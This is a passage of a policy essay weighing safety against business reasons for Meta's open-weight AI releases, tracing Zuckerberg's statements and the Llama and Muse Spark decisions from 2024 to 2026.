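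The interviewers' questions explain much of the silence in the spring. When Rogan asked about AI that escapes control, Zuckerberg gave the safety arguments. Patel had spent about ten minutes on bioweapons and other misuse in 2024 and didn't return to them in 2025. He asked directly about the American standard because he had heard Zuckerberg mention it. Stratechery's interviewer, knowing that Patel had covered the models, kept to Meta's business. When Zuckerberg chose his own subjects in 2026, he again made the arguments about scrutiny, defenders and concentrated power.

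Still, he passed up at least one good chance to make the safety argument. Patel asked in 2025 whether Meta needed to keep going if other companies were publishing good open models. Zuckerberg had earlier feared a single untrustworthy actor, so he could have answered that the world needs many suppliers. Instead he said that the others might stop, and that Meta should be careful about relying on them for the technology it was going to build. This is a sensible business answer, and it suggests that he was not thinking mainly about the safety reasons that spring.

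Most likely, the safety arguments were never his only reasons, and he used whichever reasons suited the occasion. The argument for an American standard was a useful addition after DeepSeek, when his audience was investors and officials. Nolan makes a similar point about 2026, writing that Meta probably hopes its open models will give it "a political argument for user and government support".

### Chinese models take the lead

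In January 2025 Zuckerberg told investors that the goal for Llama 4 was "to lead", but by the second half of 2026 the best open models were Chinese. 凤凰网's *扎克伯格：与中国相比，美国有个明显劣势* (2026), a Chinese-language account of an August Reuters report, describes Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash as able to compete with the top American systems. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* reports that another Moonshot model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, led the open-weight models on 3 December on an index kept by the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

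American start-ups and large firms were adopting Chinese open models because these were cheap, good and easy to customise, according to a study by the Republican chairs of two committees of the House of Representatives. The Record reported on the study in November 2026 in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs' examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They called the use of these models a security risk, warned that removing them would take years, and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also wanted the US to build up its own open models.

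Zuckerberg agrees with that last recommendation and had already argued against broad restrictions. In July he told the Financial Times that a ban on advanced Chinese AI would not be "an effective solution", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta's Zuckerberg Warns Against Curbs on Chinese AI Models* (2026). He wanted American companies to work systematically through the obstacles holding them back. Constantin adds in *Mark Zuckerberg says the US should not block Chinese AI models* (2026) that Zuckerberg criticised rivals who wanted such controls.

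He gave his reasons in the Meta essay two weeks later, arguing that keeping people from the best open models, "wherever they come from", would leave them with worse AI and put power in fewer hands. He blamed the Chinese lead partly on extra restrictions on the training data American labs can use, and wanted the government to relax them. He didn't repeat his warning about planted vulnerabilities.

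Zuckerberg deserves credit for taking this position even though a ban on Chinese models would remove the strongest competitors to Meta's own open ones. But Meta also benefits from studying those models, and he told investors in 2025 that DeepSeek had made advances Meta hoped to use. A government that restricts foreign open weights might also go on to restrict American ones.

The House chairs and Zuckerberg may disagree less than they seem to. A planted flaw in power-grid software could be disastrous, and the model would be hard to replace, so a narrow ban there is easy to defend on the grounds Zuckerberg gave Patel in 2025. The same flaw in a holiday-booking site would matter much less. His objection to centralising AI applies mainly to a ban that covered everybody, which would have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 when the American models refused to help.

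His new position is harder to reconcile with the claim that one standard will win. If standards last, every American firm that builds on Kimi today makes an American standard less likely, and he should be more worried than he sounds about allowing this. If firms can switch as soon as somebody publishes a better model, he is right to oppose a ban and concentrate on building a better model, but then an American standard was never so urgent. Companies have moved to Chinese models within a year or two, which is some evidence that Patel was right about switching, at least for ordinary commercial software.

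## Whether the safety reasons explain what Meta released

In April 2024 Patel asked Zuckerberg whether Meta would still publish the weights of a totally safe model that had cost $10 billion to develop. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg said. Since the question assumed the model was safe, his answer depended on what Meta would gain. He was usually frank about this, and he often gave business and safety reasons in the same interview. The two kinds of reasons would sometimes lead to different decisions, so Meta's later releases are some evidence of which mattered more.

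### What openness was worth to Meta

Zuckerberg's favourite precedent was the Open Compute Project, which he told Patel had saved Meta billions of dollars. He hoped for similar savings with AI. Meta expected to spend tens of billions of dollars on it over time, perhaps more than a hundred billion, so it would save billions if outsiders worked out how to run its models 10% more efficiently. He also expected outsiders to improve the models themselves. He thought Meta's apps would stay different enough from everyone else's that sharing the underlying technology wouldn't hurt them.

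Zuckerberg also had a grievance against Apple, which had sometimes refused to let Meta launch features on the iPhone. He said this upset him more than the fees Apple charged, and he didn't want a few AI companies to have the same control. That is a good reason for Meta to build its own model, but Meta would be just as independent if it kept the weights private. Publishing them frees other developers from that control, and Meta benefits only if those developers would otherwise have strengthened a rival.

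Zuckerberg didn't mention recruiting to Patel that year. He had given that reason to investors in February 2024, saying that researchers want to work on open systems that many people will use.

Against these benefits Meta has to set what it gives up. Leaving recruiting and independence aside, publishing a model makes commercial sense when:

r × S > L

Here S is Meta's spending on AI, r is the share of it that outside improvements save, and L is the profit Meta loses by giving the model away. If S is $100 billion and r is 10%, Meta saves $10 billion. In 2024 L was small, because Meta earned little from Llama directly. Zuckerberg said that if competitors had similar models, Meta wasn't "giving away some kind of crazy advantage". But he told Patel that the calculation would get trickier if the model became "more of the product itself".

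### What each set of reasons predicts

| Situation | Safety reasons | Business reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's models fall behind | Publish: a weaker model adds little danger, and outsiders still find its faults | Publish: there is little to lose, and outside help is welcome |
| They catch up | Publish: this is when open weights do most to narrow the gap with the leaders | Publish if the model only supports other products; keep it closed if Meta sells it |
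| They become more dangerous | Unclear: Zuckerberg's reservations favour keeping them closed, but his fear of concentrated power favours publishing | Unclear: a scandal would be costly, but so would losing developers |

A company that has fallen behind reveals little about its motives when it publishes a model. Llama 3.1 is more informative, because Meta published the largest version even though it presented it as a match for the leading closed models. If Meta had favoured openness only when it was behind, it would have been tempted to withhold that version. But Meta wasn't selling Llama, so business reasons also favoured publishing it.

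### How Meta came to close its best model

Zuckerberg had never ruled out closed models. He was undecided in 2023 about releasing anything close to superintelligence, and he told Patel in 2024 that he hadn't "committed to releasing every single thing that we do".

Llama 4 went badly in 2025. According to *Life After Llama*, critics alleged that its training data contained answers to benchmarks. That June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer, and began offering researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. If openness had strongly attracted researchers, Meta would have had good reason to promise more of it then.

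The New York Times reported in mid-July that Wang and other senior members of the new lab had discussed dropping Behemoth, the unreleased Llama 4 model, and developing a closed model instead. Behemoth had done poorly in internal tests.

On 30 July Zuckerberg published a letter on "personal superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that helps each person pursue their own goals. Fortune quotes him as wanting to share its benefits "as broadly as possible", then warning that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. On an earnings call the same day, he also gave investors a commercial reason for caution. He said some models were becoming too large for most people to use, and sharing those might mainly help competitors. He then repeated the safety concern and said his thinking hadn't changed much because Meta had never published everything.

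Meta launched the new lab's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. The announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), describes the model as "purpose-built for Meta's products". People could use it through Meta AI, the company's assistant, but only selected partners had API access. Fortune (2026) called it even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals.

Meta said in the announcement that it hoped to open-source future versions, and Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) quotes a similar promise from Zuckerberg on Threads. Neither the announcement nor the longer technical version of *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) gives a reason for keeping Muse Spark closed.

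Wang did give a reason in a Bloomberg interview, quoted in Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*. He said the model had "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, "particularly around bio risk". Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* supports this. Meta's testers rated the model without safeguards "high risk" for chemical and biological harm, because they couldn't rule out that it would contribute materially to an attack. With safeguards, inside Meta AI, they rated the risk "moderate or lower".

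The rating was acceptable partly because the model was closed. Meta trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also relied on detecting people who persistently tried to misuse it and on watching for suspicious behaviour over longer periods. Meta can't do either when someone runs a copy on their own computer.

But the report also contains a comparison that weakens the case for keeping Muse Spark closed. Meta tested it and three unnamed open models on tasks that are obstacles to carrying out an attack:

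| Type of task | Muse Spark | Best of the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 |

The same open model had the best score in every row. In biology, the field Wang singled out, anyone could already download a model that did slightly better on this test than the one Meta was withholding. That counted in favour of publishing Muse Spark, by the marginal-risk argument in Zuckerberg's 2024 letter. Meta may have become more cautious than he was in 2024, or it may have had other reasons for withholding the model.

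The Next Web (2026) suggested a competitive reason not to publish a model's design on the day Muse Spark came out. It argued that a company trying to catch up gives away its advantage if it publishes its design improvements. Meta had such improvements to protect, since it reported that its new methods matched Llama 4 Maverick's abilities with less than a tenth of the computing power.

### The August essay and the return to open weights

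Meta's main decisions over the next six months were these:

- 9 July 2026: Meta releases Muse Spark 1.1, without publishing the weights.
- 5 August: it launches Muse Spark 1.2, also closed.
- 10 August: Zuckerberg publishes *The Future is for Everyone*. Meta publishes the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promises those of Muse Spark 1.2.
- 12 October: it launches Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, its most capable models, through its API and its coding tool.
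- 15 October: it publishes the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 under the name Muse Spark Open.

In the essay, Zuckerberg argued at length about defenders, the balance of power and American leadership, but he wrote very little about Meta's own releases. He wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", now that its new lab was "up and running". The lab's rebuilding was thus a third explanation for the closed models, besides biological risk and competition. It is compatible with Wang's explanation, but if the danger had stopped Zuckerberg from releasing the models, it is odd that he didn't mention it.

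The essay's warning about labs that keep powerful models for themselves didn't apply to Meta, which had put Muse Spark in apps that billions of people use. A company can avoid that danger without publishing weights. But Zuckerberg also praised open source in the essay for "preventing centralization", so his fear of concentrated power gives Meta a reason to publish some models, though it doesn't explain why Meta had kept the weights of Muse Spark private since April.

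Press reports of the promise differed. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* mentioned only "a version of" Muse Spark, while Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) named version 1.2 and expected it within a few weeks. Meta kept the promise a little over nine weeks after making it, in October, when its engineers announced the release in PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026).

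The model Meta published has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). It is about twice the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model. The licence has "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use it for free, so presumably some will have to pay or ask permission.

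Muse Glimmer is much smaller, at 30 billion parameters. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) describes Meta's open models as a way to get its AI onto hardware that it doesn't control. Muse Spark Open fits that description too. Meta advertised it as running on two linked desktop computers made by Apple, which had once blocked Meta's apps. Few people will buy such a set-up, so the free weights shouldn't take many customers from the Muse assistant.

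### Whether the danger had gone away

If biological risk kept the first Muse Spark closed, something must have changed by October, and it probably wasn't that the model had become less capable. Meta (2026) couldn't rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 would be "high risk" without safeguards, both in chemistry and biology and in cybersecurity, where it had rated the April model lower. Version 1.2 came out 27 days later. Meta therefore seems to have published a model that was probably worrying in both fields, after withholding an earlier one that had worried it only in chemistry and biology.

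Better safeguards could explain this. Meta lists three kinds for the April model: filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, and guardrails in the surrounding system. The published weights retain the effects of the filtering and refusal training, but the guardrails remain on Meta's servers. Meta gave the open version more safety training, which PyTorch describes as making the model harder to misuse without those guardrails.

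That helps when people run the model unmodified. It won't stop someone who fine-tunes the refusals away, as Patel had pointed out in 2024. Meta's engineers also provided software for fine-tuning the model on the day of the release, which was normal, since fine-tuning is much of the point of open weights. Because users can fine-tune the model, the most important test is the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, in which its staff fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could.

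In April, Meta promised in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) to apply the same standards to open and closed models. When it announced Muse Spark Open, Meta said the model had met the thresholds for release and referred readers to the model card for detailed results, with a full report to follow. It didn't mention a test like OpenAI's in the announcement. Meta had also renamed the framework that contains the thresholds since July, so a careful reader would check whether the thresholds had changed too.

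Another possible explanation is that other companies' open models had improved so much that Muse Spark 1.2 added little danger. This is plausible, given how good the Chinese models were by then. But in April an open model had already matched Muse Spark on two of the three kinds of task, so the same argument would have largely justified a release then.

The business reasons explain the timing more easily than the safety reasons do. L, the profit Meta loses by giving a model away, is highest while that model is the best one Meta sells, and falls when a better one replaces it. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 three days after launching Muse Wonder. It had kept them private for 71 days, slightly longer than the two-month lead that Zuckerberg called "incredibly valuable" in the essay. According to PyTorch, the open model also shares its base model with Muse Spark 1.3, so if outsiders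 find ways to run it faster, Meta can probably use them for 1.3 as well, which is almost the same reasoning as for Open Compute.

### Two readings of the record

On an unflattering reading, Zuckerberg's safety arguments served Meta's interests while it was behind its competitors. Meta gave up little revenue by releasing weights when it had no AI models to sell, and its openness attracted developers who might otherwise have stayed with OpenAI. Once Meta had a model worth selling, it kept the weights private. Siegler wrote in *Meta's "Open"-ish New AI Models* that Meta's plans felt like "the same proprietary playbook everyone else follows". OpenAI and Google also publish some weights and sell access to their best models. In 2024 Zuckerberg had made fun of investors who assumed that Meta's openness was a temporary phase before it went proprietary, but two years later their assumption looked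 fairly accurate.

But being behind can't be the whole explanation, because Meta was still behind when it kept Muse Spark closed. It acknowledged gaps in coding and in long tasks that a model carries out by itself, and in July Fortune (2026) reported that version 1.1 still trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models on one coding leaderboard. The bigger change was that Meta had started to treat the model as a product. Llama had mostly supported Facebook and WhatsApp, but by October Meta was charging for Muse through an API and subscriptions. Zuckerberg had told Patel that openness would be a harder choice in this situation.

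The kinder reading is that Zuckerberg always judged each release separately and went back to open releases when he could. His reservations about openness date from 2023, when Meta had no frontier model to protect. When Meta launched Muse Spark, it said it hoped to open later versions, and six months later it published a very large one. Muse Spark 1.2 was closed for ten weeks, which also gave Meta a chance to see how people misused it before making an irreversible decision. In September 2026 Zuckerberg said that not everything Meta does is open source, which was also true when he was promoting Llama.

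This reading has a weakness too, because almost any decision is consistent with case-by-case judgement unless Meta states its criteria beforehand. In 2024 Patel said he wished Meta would write down what would make it withhold a model. Zuckerberg called this "a fair point" on existential risk, but said Meta was concentrating on everyday harms such as fraud and violence. Meta now has written thresholds, so outsiders can at least ask whether it follows them.

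Safety and business reasons probably both contributed. Meta's testers found a serious biological risk in the first Muse Spark, and some people at the company very likely cared about it. But the business reasons explain what Meta published, and when, better than the safety reasons do. There is no clear public case of Meta keeping a model closed for safety when publishing it would have helped the business.

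### What evidence would separate them

Most of Meta's decisions are poor tests of Zuckerberg's safety reasons because Meta had commercial reasons to make the same choices. Muse Glimmer was small, so it was neither very dangerous nor very valuable to keep. The first Muse Spark was risky to publish and also worth protecting from competitors. The safety reasons would deserve more credit if Meta published a safe model even though doing so would lose Meta money, or withheld a dangerous one that it could release without losing any.

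Muse Spark Open may be close to the second case, since Muse Wonder had just replaced it at the top of Meta's range. A determined attempt to make it dangerous would show how close. If it turned out to be much more helpful to an attacker than other open models, Meta would have published a dangerous model when it had little to lose by doing so, and Wang's explanation for April would look weak. If even experts could get little harmful help from it, the kinder reading would be much more plausible.

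Dated internal records would also help test Wang's account. The discussion that The New York Times reported took place about nine months before Muse Spark came out, which suggests that some of Meta's leaders wanted a closed model before they had Muse Spark's test results. But it doesn't show that Meta had decided on one. Records would be strong evidence for Wang's account if they showed that Meta planned to publish Muse Spark until the biological results came in, and strong evidence against it if they showed that Meta already planned to keep the model closed and didn't revise that plan after the tests.

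Meta's next decisions will also be evidence of its reasons. If it publishes Muse Wonder's weights shortly after launching a successor, and does the same with the next model, it is following a product schedule. Safety is influencing its decisions if it withholds an outdated model because of a test result, or if its independent directors use their new power to refuse a release that Zuckerberg wants.

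### Why an interested speaker may still be right

This evidence about Meta's motives can't show whether open weights make AI safer. A company can profit from a claim that is true, as bicycle manufacturers do when they say cycling is good for the heart. Zuckerberg's claim that outsiders find faults in open models also serves Meta's interests, but researchers with no stake in the company can check it, and their studies of Llama and Qwen largely support it.

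Zuckerberg's commercial interest matters more when he asks people to take his word for something. Outsiders can't easily check whether Meta would have withheld a profitable model if the tests had gone worse, or how its staff weighed the biological risk against the competition. His interest also gives him little reason to mention objections, such as the fact that nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded, so listeners have to look for them elsewhere.

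A commercial motive can make a policy more dependable while the incentive lasts. Developers who built on Llama could count on new versions while Meta gained from supplying them. *Life After Llama* reports that many of those developers were worried when Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. They still had the old weights, but Zuckerberg's arguments for openness had never obliged Meta to release the weights of later models.
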